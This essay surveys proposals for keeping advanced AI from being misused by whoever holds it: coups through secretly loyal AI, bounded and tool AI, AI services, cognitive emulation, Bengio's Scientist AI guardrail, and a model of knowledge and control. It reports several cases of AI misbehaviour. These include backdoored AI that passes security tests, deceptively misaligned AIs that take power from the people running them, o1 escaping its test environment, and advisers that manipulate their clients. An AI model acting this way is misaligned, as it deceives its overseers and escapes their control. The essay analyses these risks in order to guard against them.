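Sabotage by foreign rivals does little to protect people in the holder's own country from the holder. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The people most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, any of whom may be asked to hold a protective AI.

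Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the country, and these people can refuse. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to the leader no longer needs their consent. Strikes also lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work.

An AI's loyalty may also be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, some of which eventually control military robots. The robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.

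A third danger is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a person. The few people who controlled them could use them to secretly develop weapons or hack into the army's robots. They would not need to defeat a whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces failed to intervene.

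Forethought's case rests mostly on scenarios, which Forethought says require far more capable AI than existed in April 2025. Secret loyalty has some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The larger scenarios depend on institutions as well as AI. For example, a country that never put its military robots under one commander would be much harder to take over.

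### Limits that bind the holder

A limit can bind the holder only if the holder cannot remove it alone. One way to arrange this is to divide control over the model's weights. Forethought recommends requiring several people to approve any use of a version without safeguards, or requiring everyone to use it through an interface that records their actions. Different teams should run different stages of development, and several people should review the code. These rules must apply to the most senior executives, who are most able to demand an exception.

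To verify such an arrangement, outsiders need access records that executives cannot alter. They also need a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone changes the model, stored in several safe places. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed that copy since the developer made the fingerprint, but not that the model was free of secret loyalties to begin with or that no other copy exists. Engineers also routinely fine-tune models for legitimate research, and any of this work could produce a version without the limits. Forethought says researchers still need to find a reliable defence against this.

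Developers could also train an AI to obey the law instead of the company. An essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes making this a legal duty, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the model differently. Such an AI should refuse to carry out a private pivotal act, because breaking into competitors' data centres is a crime. It could still help a government enforce a treaty. Such training would constrain a company more than a government, because a government that controls the legislature can change the law. Forethought also points out that the law may be unclear, and that some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, may not be illegal.

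Testing the model's behaviour is not enough to verify that it obeys the law, because a secretly loyal AI would pass the tests. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it, including the code's change history. Auditors should also review records of how people use the model. Someone searching for weaknesses in a government's software, for instance, could be preparing to repair it or to attack it, and which one may become clear only over many sessions.

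Planned Obsolescence also proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none has exclusive access. It warns that AI may soon do most AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous lead in ability. The government might then have to rely on one company's AI for protection against that same AI. If everyone could buy the model, other companies and public bodies could use it to defend themselves.

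An inspector would have to know about every model the company runs. The inspector could look for undeclared models by comparing the company's declared work with the computation its data centres perform. The inspector would also have to confirm that customers get the same model the staff use, which is harder if the company sells versions with different safeguards. Even with the same model, customers would be less powerful than the company if it ran a million copies and each customer could afford only ten.

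A duty to sell also conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from the public. Forethought would therefore vary access by ability, sharing help with strategy widely, giving cyber abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and putting military abilities under the oversight of several government bodies. In each case it wants to prevent any one party from having sole access.

All three limits require inspectors who understand the systems they inspect. If one project is far ahead of everyone else, its auditors may know too little to recognise a secret loyalty in its AI, and any AI they borrow from the project to help might share that loyalty. Several projects at a similar level could check one another's systems. But Planned Obsolescence notes that a close race leaves developers less time for safety, so the competition that restrains a holder also makes it more likely that somebody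 will lose control of an AI.

An AI that can overpower every rival government can also overpower an inspector, so the limits have to be working before anyone has such a system. Forethought hopes that leaders will accept the limits early, before they know who will be ahead.

### Whether the holder would really hold the power

Aguirre, who proposed the caps on computation discussed earlier, doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence in this way. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their builders. He considers control meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects people to lose control whatever restrictions they start with, because they would be competing against something faster, more strategic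 and more capable than they are.

That argument is weaker if the AI is assumed to obey, since it would not resist. But Aguirre does not think even perfect alignment would preserve human control. One possible reason is the speed of advanced AI, which Forethought estimates could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. A president who read a report every evening would be approving up to a year's work at a time, and would depend on the AI to explain it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how whole societies might lose control without any AI seizing power. People might hand over one decision after another because each step saves time or money, until they can no longer manage without the AI.

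If Aguirre is right, the winner of the race to superintelligence would gain no lasting power, and a selfish leader who understood this would have good reason to support a halt. But a leader who wrongly expects to stay in control will still race, and rivals will still have reason to fear the outcome.

His argument also leaves out AIs that fall short of superintelligence. A small group might control many of them for long enough to take over a country, and then lose power to them. Forethought considers this possible if the AIs are deceptively misaligned, meaning they hide their real aims. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued on LessWrong that an attempted coup would give such AIs an unusually good opportunity, because its leaders would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those AIs under control.

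## The case for AI confined to one domain or to answering questions

Real AI systems are better at some tasks than at others. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist may be unable to write a letter. Developers might therefore give an AI the abilities a useful task requires and leave out others it would need to cause a catastrophe. Most of the arguments so far are based instead on treating an AI's power as a single quantity, so that a system powerful enough to protect people may also be powerful enough to destroy them.

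### Strong where it is useful, weak where it is dangerous

Suppose four abilities matter for an AI system in a drug laboratory, and testers can score each from 0 to 100. To do useful research, the system needs at least 70 in chemistry and 60 in experimental design. To escape its operators' control, it would need either at least 60 in persuasion, to talk a member of staff into helping it, or at least 65 in computer engineering, to copy itself to another machine. A system that scores 80 in chemistry, 70 in design, 20 in persuasion and 30 in computer engineering can do the research but cannot escape by either route.

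In general, let aᵢ be the system's score in ability i, pᵢ the score that the useful task requires, and dᵣᵢ the score that route r to a catastrophe requires. The system can do the task if aᵢ is at least pᵢ for every ability. It is safe if it falls short in at least one ability on every route. Some system can meet both conditions only if every route r includes an ability for which

pᵢ < dᵣᵢ.

Suppose making a chemical weapon requires a skill level of 65 in chemistry and 50 in experimental design. Any system able to do the research would then also be able to make the weapon, even if it is weak at everything else.

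People who use or steal the system can supply abilities it lacks. A thief who scores 75 in persuasion and 80 in computer engineering can make up for the system's weakness in both. If the stronger partner does each part of the work, only the higher score in each ability matters. Leaving out an ability therefore protects only against those who cannot supply it themselves. Weakness at persuasion may stop a system from manipulating its operators, but it would not stop a government from using the system's skill in chemistry.

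Mateusz bases his proposal for Bounded AI on this many-dimensional picture. He conjectures that AI can safely deliver the main benefits of superintelligence while staying in the "Goldilocks Zone", below the combinations of abilities that make a catastrophe possible. He leaves open whether the zone exists, how large it is, and whether a system that starts inside it would stay there. The system might leave the zone by learning or modifying itself, or because people altered it or gave it different work.

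Mateusz's evidence that an AI can be good at one task and bad at another dates from early 2025. OpenAI's model o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after being taught how. OpenAI's research assistant Deep Research failed to add four-digit numbers, which the older GPT-4o did easily. These failures are weak evidence about current models. They were also accidental, and a developer who relies on a weakness has to be able to create and maintain it deliberately. Mateusz also draws a parallel with humans. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, yet dyslexia or dyscalculia can impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact. He does not claim to know whether AI is similar.

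### Bounds inside and outside the domain

A Bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to constraints there. To judge whether a system qualifies, Mateusz asks how large its effects could be, both in the domain and in the rest of the world, and whether people could interrupt them in time. Together, the answers must be enough to infer that using the system will not cause unacceptable damage.

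He wants stronger bounds outside the domain, because people usually have less control there. Effects inside the domain must not be able to spread beyond it, so it needs a boundary or must have no channel for them to pass through. The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. The larger the possible effects, or the less certain their size, the more confident people must be that they can interrupt those effects.

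Mateusz's laboratory assistant must be poor at human psychology and computer engineering, but it has to be able to use search tools and search through possible chemicals based on what it finds in the research literature. It also has to design tests on cells or organoids (miniature tissues grown in a laboratory) and correct faults while a test is running. The grid for this assistant might look as follows.

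| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | A bad reaction could damage equipment, but someone outside the system approves each experiment first | Staff can stop a reaction if they notice the problem early enough |
| Outside the laboratory | A harmful drug could reach many patients, but only after trials on animals and people | Doctors can withdraw a drug, though slow-acting harm may appear only after years of use |

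The last cell is the weakest. Mateusz recognises that a drug's harm may appear only in the long run, or only in patients unlike those in the trials. Searching too hard could make this more likely, because the search might find a chemical that scores well on every test but is still dangerous. He would therefore steer the search towards candidates that resemble drugs people have already tested, and would try them on simulated organs. This is similar to Yudkowsky's conservative concepts and has the same drawback, since the most valuable drug may be unlike any existing one.

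The bounds have to apply to the whole system, including the software around the model. A model may become more capable with software that lets it plan and use tools, and less capable when someone monitors its reasoning. But added safeguards work only on a model too weak to get around them, so Mateusz would match them to limits on the model itself. He also says monitoring could fail if a very capable system planned in ways that left no readable trace, or if heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, turned its written reasoning into something that no longer resembled human language.

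Mateusz also discusses a stranger design that uses a language as the boundary. Developers would train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A second, less intelligent system would translate its output into English, but only when the subject was medical research. The scientific AI could not manipulate the staff directly, and if it escaped, new Sumerian text on the internet would reveal the escape. Mateusz does not necessarily take the idea seriously, but it shows that such a boundary restrains the AI rather than its holder, who would only have to train another translator.

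### Where benefit and damage take the same abilities

Mateusz's list of high-risk domains includes medical research, the laboratory assistant's field, along with self-driving cars, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. In these domains, the useful abilities are largely the same as the dangerous ones. He sketches an AI programmer that must be good at writing software but unable to introduce deliberate weaknesses. These abilities are hard to separate because a programmer who knows how to close a security hole generally knows how to leave one open. Formal proofs and extensive tests might catch a weakness in the finished program, but the AI would still be able to introduce one.

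Mateusz expects the danger to be greatest where an AI can do great good as well as great harm. Few people would use a system that could only do damage, unless they were malicious. If a system could also bring large benefits, its developers have an incentive to be optimistic about its safety and to prepare for small, immediate failures instead of rare, enormous ones.

His most important concession is to rule out a Bounded AI that automates alignment research as a whole. People can bound a system's effects in a domain only if they understand that domain well, and he thinks they still understand alignment very poorly, while the possible damage is very large. A Bounded AI might take over some parts of the work if people can reliably oversee or verify them. Ruling out full automation removes one of the more attractive protective tasks, since Christiano and Ngo both hoped that AI could advance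 alignment research before it became able to take over the world.

One reader of the proposal repeated Yudkowsky's point that restraint by the leading companies would not be enough, and thought bounded systems should aim at a pivotal act. The reader's ideal was an AI that reasons very well in one narrow domain but cannot reason well about taking over the world, though the reader doubted that anyone yet knows how to build one. Mateusz agreed that he was imagining a world in which good bounded systems make people less eager to build unbounded ones.

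### AI services

Bounded AI limits one system at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes that a large collection of limited systems, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", could do everything people want from a general AI. Each service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, and delivers a bounded result using limited time and resources.

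Drexler's main example is translation. A system may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, and Drexler would let it have superhuman knowledge of all three. But each job starts with a text and ends with its translation. If developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something else, such as gathering resources or protecting itself from being switched off, lowers its score. Drexler thus limits the task but not the knowledge, whereas Mateusz would often limit both.

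Drexler also separates a system's development from its use, whereas people tend to imagine an AI that learns from its own experience and rewrites itself. A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, can collect the experience of thousands of cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to all of them. The version on the road then stays the same until the next release, so earlier tests still apply to it. Drexler thinks AI research can speed up in the same way, with separate services that search for better algorithms, design chips or run tests, and no single agent that improves itself.

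The obvious objection is that the collection of AI services as a whole has no limit. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, and that the collection includes the service of developing new services. It could therefore build the unsafe agents it was supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler acknowledges this, and expects that AI services could empower people who intend harm. He also warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to, and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

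A company or a state that holds many services can pursue open-ended goals with them. Drexler considers it natural that human organisations would use AI services to gain resources and power, even though seeking either would only impede the services themselves. In his preface, he says that his approach makes it easier to address what AI systems might choose to do, and draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. The approach is a strong answer to misaligned AI because it explains how an extremely capable system could lack any reason to seize power. It offers much less protection against whoever holds the services, because each service may fall below D on the scale used earlier while the collection is far above it.

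### Copying human reasoning

Drexler allows a service to be a black box as long as people control what goes in and comes out, but the London start-up Conjecture wanted to limit how a system reasons. Its February 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, starts from the fact that nobody can list a large language model's abilities in advance. Users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. A developer may therefore train a model that seems harmless and learn only later that it has become dangerous.

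Conjecture's remedy is an AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would break a task into the steps a person would take and build a component for each. A component might be ordinary code or a small trained model, as long as it did what the human step does and had no hidden side effects. Conjecture calls any computation that works for unknown reasons "Magic", and would use as little of it as possible and record where it was used. The component that plans strategy, for instance, might be unable to program, so it would have to write a specification in English and pass it to a person or a separate program. People could read the specification before it was used.

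The reason for imitating people is that societies know roughly what people can do. Laws, audits and office routines assume that nobody thinks a thousand times better than everyone else. Conjecture proposes a test for whether a system is within the range of human ability. It should be possible to replace the people in any organisation with emulations without drastically changing how the organisation behaves.

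That test is good for judging reasoning, but it does little to address scale. A company could replace one careful accountant with an emulation and notice no difference. If it replaced ten accountants with ten million emulations, each could still think like a person, but the company would gain power that no one writing accounting law foresaw. A commenter on the proposal also doubted that human institutions are as safe as Conjecture assumes, since people have not learned how to stop the leaders of powerful corporations from behaving badly.

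Others asked how Conjecture would build such a system and why anyone would prefer it to a stronger black box. Conjecture had withheld most technical details, saying that other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so readers could not judge whether the method would work. It accepted that its path to AGI would be slower, and compared the choice to one between the chess programs Deep Blue, which required a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which taught itself and was far stronger and in some sense simpler.

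Conjecture is unusually direct about the risk that its design could be repurposed. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) says that the design, done well, would shift the risk from misalignment to misuse. Connor Leahy, one of the company's founders, went further in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He expected that someone could make an emulation superhuman by changing some variables, after which the safety argument would fail and people would die. Whoever controls the system could therefore remove the limit. Leahy planned to keep the system secure with the help of national governments and to use the wealth it produced to pay others not to build AGI. The limited AI would then protect people by funding a halt to AGI development, and everyone else would have to trust Conjecture and its partners not to change the variables.

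### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's definition of tool AI does not depend on how a system is built. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (doing a wide range of things) and high intelligence (doing them well). He argues that developers should avoid combining all three.

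Systems with only one of the traits are the least worrying. An auction bot acts on its own but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very well. AlphaGo is superhuman, but only at the game of Go. Systems with two traits are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre compares a dangerous tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but has no plans of its own, and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

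The scheme has since gained wider support. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from leading AI companies and government safety institutes, published a consensus on research priorities that uses the same three traits. One of its examples is a future self-driving car that drives better than any person. The car would combine autonomy with intelligence, but the group considered the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could only drive.

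The group matched each trait with a way of limiting it. Developers can limit autonomy by sandboxing an agent, which restricts what it can affect. They can limit generality by unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker system when a task does not need a strong one, as with most everyday requests for facts or summaries. The group warned that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities are not always reliable or competitive. It also reported that the most advanced systems had become more autonomous, general and intelligent, so developers have been moving towards the combination that Aguirre wants to prohibit.

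The three traits describe the danger from a system acting alone much better than the danger from one that a person is using. When an AI is general and intelligent but not autonomous, a user who carries out its plans supplies the autonomy. Narrow autonomous systems can become general collectively if someone coordinates them. Aguirre recommends combining components so that only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and people can monitor how the parts work together. Because the combined system is already general and capable, its safety depends on keeping it under control.

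Aguirre wants that control to come with guarantees, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other machines whose failure could kill people. The best reason would be a mathematical proof. People can now prove simple properties of quite short programs, such as that a person can always shut the program down, and he hopes AI will help extend this to much larger ones. Even a perfect proof of that property would not show whether the person able to shut the program down would want to.

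Aguirre believes people would give up surprisingly little without AGI, because human experts with excellent tools could achieve most of what people hope AGI would do. Some cures would arrive later, which he accepts is a real loss. He thinks tool AI is probably manageable as long as it stays about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. The leading systems are already well beyond that level.

### Answering without acting

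In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an earlier kind of tool AI that does not act at all. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some good alternatives, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car.

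The article *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would display both, and a person could immediately reject the first.

Karnofsky distinguished such a tool from an oracle in a box, which is an AI that has its own aims and that people confine and question. He thought a tool would have no aims, so there would be nothing to confine. It would follow its instructions to rank options and display them, and he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He also thought programmers could separate calculation from action in most or all modern software. If a general AI worked this way, people could use it to study how to build a safe agent, which might make earlier work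 on the problem unnecessary.

Fuzzy definitions make such a limit hard to enforce. An assistant that drafts an email and waits for approval is a tool. If it sends every draft that the user hasn't rejected within ten seconds, it is in practice an agent, even though the user can still reject each draft. Mateusz expects people who want large effects to exploit this vagueness while technically complying with a tool-only rule. Bounded AI reduces the problem by permitting agents within narrow domains, but then people have to define the limits of each domain instead.

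Agents are also more useful than tools. A passenger who wants to reach the airport would usually prefer a taxi to a map. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will be less capable as well as less valuable, in part because an agent can choose what to investigate and how to use its computing time. A system that can run an experiment when it is unsure will learn things that it couldn't learn from existing data alone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers may get agents even when they ask for tools, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a fault that was blocking its task.

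Suppose a user asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the money, staff and equipment available. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself one of the user's resources, and probably the most effective. The best plan will then often be to let the AI do the work. An honest tool could give this advice because it was true, without any hidden desire for freedom, and a user in a hurry would have good reason to take it.

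### Turning a predictor into an agent

A small program can turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. The program prompts the system for what a competent person would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats the process. Companies now sell agents that work this way and can operate a browser or a whole computer. These agents run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, and researchers have found that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it works as an agent.

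Software can turn even an honest forecaster that never proposes a plan into a planner. The software could generate 10,000 candidate plans, ask the forecaster how likely each is to succeed, and carry out the one with the best odds. The forecaster would only make forecasts, but the combined system would select plans as an agent does. If the candidates came from an accurate model of human behaviour, the system would be roughly a quantilizer with q = 0.0001, and Taylor's bound would apply. There would be no such guarantee if the candidates came from any other source.

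A provider can try to detect users who do this and cut them off, but a thief or the holder faces no such obstacle. Restricting an AI to answering questions therefore limits its reach but not the intelligence that makes an agent dangerous. Some researchers still see an advantage in this arrangement. They expect training on fixed data to provide most of a system's intelligence, so the part that acts can stay small and simple enough for people to inspect. This would help developers who want a safe agent, but someone who wanted a dangerous one could attach a different program to the same model.

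### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has revived the idea of a system that only answers questions. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One component, a world model, would generate theories that could explain the data, and a second would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty. If two theories explained the evidence equally well but disagreed about whether a drug was safe, the answer should reflect the disagreement. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

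Besides helping with research, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents built by others. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would break a safety rule, and would block it if the probability was too high. Since rules are often ambiguous, it would consider every plausible interpretation. Suppose a rule forbids disrupting essential services, and an agent wants to restart a hospital's booking system. The chance of breaking the rule might be one in a million if "essential" covers only emergency care, but one in ten if it includes appointments. A guardrail with a threshold of one in a thousand would block the action.

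The proposal thereby accepts that people will build agents, and puts a system without goals in charge of checking them. Bengio and colleagues hope to guarantee that it would catch unsafe actions, within known error bounds. But the threshold has to be extremely low when agents are numerous. If the guardrail permits any action with a probability of harm up to t, and its estimates are right, then N actions can cause up to

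N × t

harmful events on average. With t at one in a million, a company whose agents take ten million actions a day could see ten such events every day. To keep the average to one in a century, t would have to be about three in a trillion. Nobody can confirm so small a probability by trial and error, so confidence in it would have to come from the theory behind the guardrail.

The guardrail must also understand an action's consequences well enough to judge them, which may take nearly as much knowledge as the agent has. That knowledge would make it useful to someone planning an attack, as any good forecaster would be. The guardrail also restrains only agents whose actions have to pass through it. Whoever controls the guardrail could disconnect it, or use its estimates to find out which harmful plans were most likely to work.

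### People who follow dangerous answers

An answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the safety of a system that only answers questions depends on its users. In the example about preventing suffering, even a careless person would reject the plan to kill everybody. But few people could judge a ten-thousand-step plan to cure all diseases, and a general AI would be most useful for plans like that. Users might follow such a plan without understanding the purpose of each step, which would give the system about as much influence as if it had acted by itself.

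*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways answers could go wrong without any malice. A system rewarded for correct answers might steer its users towards easy and useless questions. It might also favour answers that make the world easier to predict. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers then trained the system to repeat answers that had proved accurate, they would be rewarding it for causing the failure.

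Drexler offers a partial remedy for manipulative advice, which is to score each plan an adviser recommends by what would happen if the client carried it out. Suppose the adviser can recommend a plan worth 100 to the client, which the client has a 30% chance of accepting, or one worth 60 with a 90% chance. If developers score the adviser by actual results, the first plan averages 30 and the second 54, so the adviser learns to recommend the worse plan and to use any wording that makes acceptance more likely. Under Drexler's method, the first plan scores 100 and the second 60, and persuasive wording adds nothing. Drexler still expects competition to favour systems whose messages appeal to people, whether or not those messages are good for them, because customers choose the advisers they like.

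Making an AI's advice honest does not stop a user who wants to do harm. Aguirre notes that someone with enough money could already hire chemists to make a new chemical weapon, but that it is hard to find a team and persuade it to do something plainly illegal and wrong. A powerful tool would provide the expertise and do what the user asked. Aguirre thinks better versions of existing safeguards may be enough as long as developers control the models and who can use them. Since users can probably strip the safeguards from a published model, he would restrict publication much as governments restrict the details of nuclear weapons. That would keep the unrestricted tool from most people, but its developer and any government with access to it would still have the expertise without needing to persuade chemists to help.

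## The case for limiting knowledge and access rather than intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that governments and developers should mainly restrict what an AI knows and what it can do, and worry less about how intelligent it is. Luuk's theory of AI risk rests on the kind of difference that lets a mediocre engineer with the keys to a power station do more damage than a brilliant one locked in an empty room.

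*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise holds that a system's danger depends on its access, its autonomy and the safeguards around it as well as its capability. It adds that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. A cap on intelligence would do little to make such systems easier to control.

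### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk calls one system more intelligent than another if, with the same knowledge and the same amount of computation, it proposes more ideas that turn out to be right when tested. Suppose two systems have read the same papers and each suggests ten compounds that might kill a bacterium. If four of the first system's compounds work in laboratory tests and only one of the second's does, the first system is more intelligent in this field. Under this definition, a system that improves by reading more papers has gained knowledge rather than intelligence.

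In this scheme, knowledge consists of the tested facts a system can reach without running experiments or gaining new permissions. That includes the internet if the system may read it, but not a private database it would have to break into. Control is the set of actions the system can carry out with its current tools, permissions and physical access. This means the AI's control over the world, not people's control over the AI.

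Luuk scores each quantity from 0 to 1 and writes a system's impact as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. The first term stands for discovery, in which intelligence works on existing knowledge to produce something new. The second stands for know-how, since a system with a good recipe and the means to follow it doesn't need much intelligence. The last stands for control alone. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or engineering.

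Archimedes illustrates why intelligence needs knowledge. He was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, no long record of planetary observations and none of the nineteenth-century experiments with light.

Under Luuk's formula, a system that scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control has an impact of 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.39. Cutting its intelligence to 0.1 lowers that only to 0.31, while halving its control lowers it to 0.195. This difference follows from how Luuk wrote the formula. Control multiplies every term, so halving it always halves the total. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1, even with perfect knowledge, raises impact only from two to three times the control score. The formula therefore cannot be evidence that control matters more than intelligence, and Luuk describes it as an accounting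 device rather than a measured law. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any single equation that multiplies such factors, because different routes to catastrophe depend on different factors.

The formula also describes only a single moment. A system might use its intelligence to gain knowledge or control it did not start with, and the case for limiting intelligence rests largely on that possibility. Luuk discusses this possibility in a separate account of how a catastrophe would unfold.

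### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

By "fast" Luuk means within minutes to a couple of weeks of each step becoming possible, as opposed to months or years. A fast catastrophe would follow if these conditions held:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent already has the knowledge that a catastrophe requires, or it has only part of it.
3. If it has only part, it quickly acquires the rest.
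4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control, such as command of critical machinery.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It soon uses that ability.

The fifth condition follows almost automatically from the first four. The sixth is the alignment problem. Luuk sets it aside and asks what would happen if somebody or something did misuse the ability. He accepts that a catastrophe could also happen by accident or slowly.

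Luuk's proposals would limit the knowledge in the second and third conditions and the control in the fourth. How well they would work depends on how the agent would cause a catastrophe. If a machine able to cause one already exists, the agent only has to get past whatever protects it. If everything can be done on computers, the agent may learn and act very quickly. But if the agent has to invent something physical, it needs experiments, which take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. In drug research, making a compound takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and trials on patients take years. A superintelligence might choose better compounds, but it could not make a slow side effect appear sooner.

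If new nanotechnology takes years of experiments, there is good reason to doubt stories in which an AI thinks for a few days and then releases a new kind of nanomachine. The same delay would hold back anyone who wanted to use nanomachines to protect the world. An AI that had to melt every GPU within months, for example, would be too late.

### How much faster an intelligent agent is

Luuk gives a formula for how much sooner a more intelligent agent finds something useful. Suppose an agent has a list of hypotheses, of which a share r is productive. With probability b it picks the best one outright. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each try is therefore

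b + (1 − b)r.

For two agents with probabilities b₁ and b₂, the first agent's advantage is

M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r).

Let b₁ be 0.9, b₂ be 0.1 and r be 0.1. The stronger agent succeeds on 91% of its tries and the weaker one on 19%, so M is about 4.8. If every hypothesis is productive, M is 1, because any choice works. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards an upper limit of b₁/b₂, which is 9 here.

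Luuk stresses that this ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, but that is true only if b₁ and b₂ stay the same. A problem may be hard because people hardly ever pick the best idea outright. If b₂ were one in 10,000 and only one hypothesis in a million were productive, an agent with b₁ = 0.9 would be about 8,900 times as fast. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, let alone for a superintelligence, so the formula does not show that the advantage would be small.

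### The simulations

Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries. Each simulated world contains 100 real hypotheses, usually mixed with decoys that yield nothing. An agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as an engineer cannot test a jet engine until someone has made the right alloys. Tests take 100 times as long in the physical scenarios as in the digital ones. Two scenarios add authorization steps, which represent approvals and waiting periods, to the ten hypotheses on which the most others depend. These steps make each of the ten take 20 times as long to test in the digital world and 5 times as long in the physical one.

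Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at five levels of intelligence. The table compares a "regular" agent, with b = 0.1, and a "superintelligent" one, with b = 0.9. It shows the average time an agent took to make every gain it could, measured in units of one digital test.

| Scenario | Knowledge at the start | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots, with no decoys | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8x |
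| Disaster waiting to happen, with three decoys per real hypothesis | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5x |
| Digital, with nine decoys per real hypothesis | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6x |
| Digital, with authorization steps | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8x |
| Physical, with nine decoys per real hypothesis | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9x |
| Physical, with authorization steps | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5x |

Luuk draws two main lessons. First, a large advantage over a regular agent need not mean fast progress. Adding decoys to the first scenario raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8x to 7.5x, mostly because the regular agent became much slower, while the superintelligent agent took about as long as before. Second, authorization steps slow intelligent agents proportionally the most. In the digital scenarios, they cut the advantage from 8.6x to 2.8x, because an intelligent agent wastes little time on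 bad ideas and so spends most of its time on compulsory waiting.

But the size of the advantage is a poor measure of safety, because safety depends on how soon a dangerous agent finishes. The digital authorization steps delayed the superintelligent agent by 41 units and the regular agent by 56. The advantage shrank because 41 units is a long delay for an agent that would otherwise have finished in 10.5. Even with that delay, the superintelligent agent finished well before a regular agent that faced no authorization steps.

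In Luuk's simulations, limiting a superintelligent agent's intelligence caused more delay than adding authorization steps. In the digital world, the steps raised the time from 10.5 to 51.5, while reducing the agent's intelligence to the regular level raised it to 90.3. In the physical world, the steps raised the time from 979 to 1,846, and lower intelligence raised it to 8,753. These results depend on the settings, and waiting periods about twice as long would have roughly closed the gap in the digital world. Still, the simulations do not show that limiting access works better than limiting intelligence.

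The results are even weaker evidence about knowledge. Luuk says that even superintelligent agents take longer when they start with little knowledge. Yet the superintelligent agent took 10.5 units to finish the open digital scenario, where it started with 10% of the knowledge, and 12.2 and 13.1 units to finish the two scenarios where it started with 70%. The other low-knowledge scenarios took longer, but they also had slower tests or authorization steps. Luuk mentions a separate comparison in which less initial knowledge did cause delay, but gives no figures for it.

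### What the model leaves out

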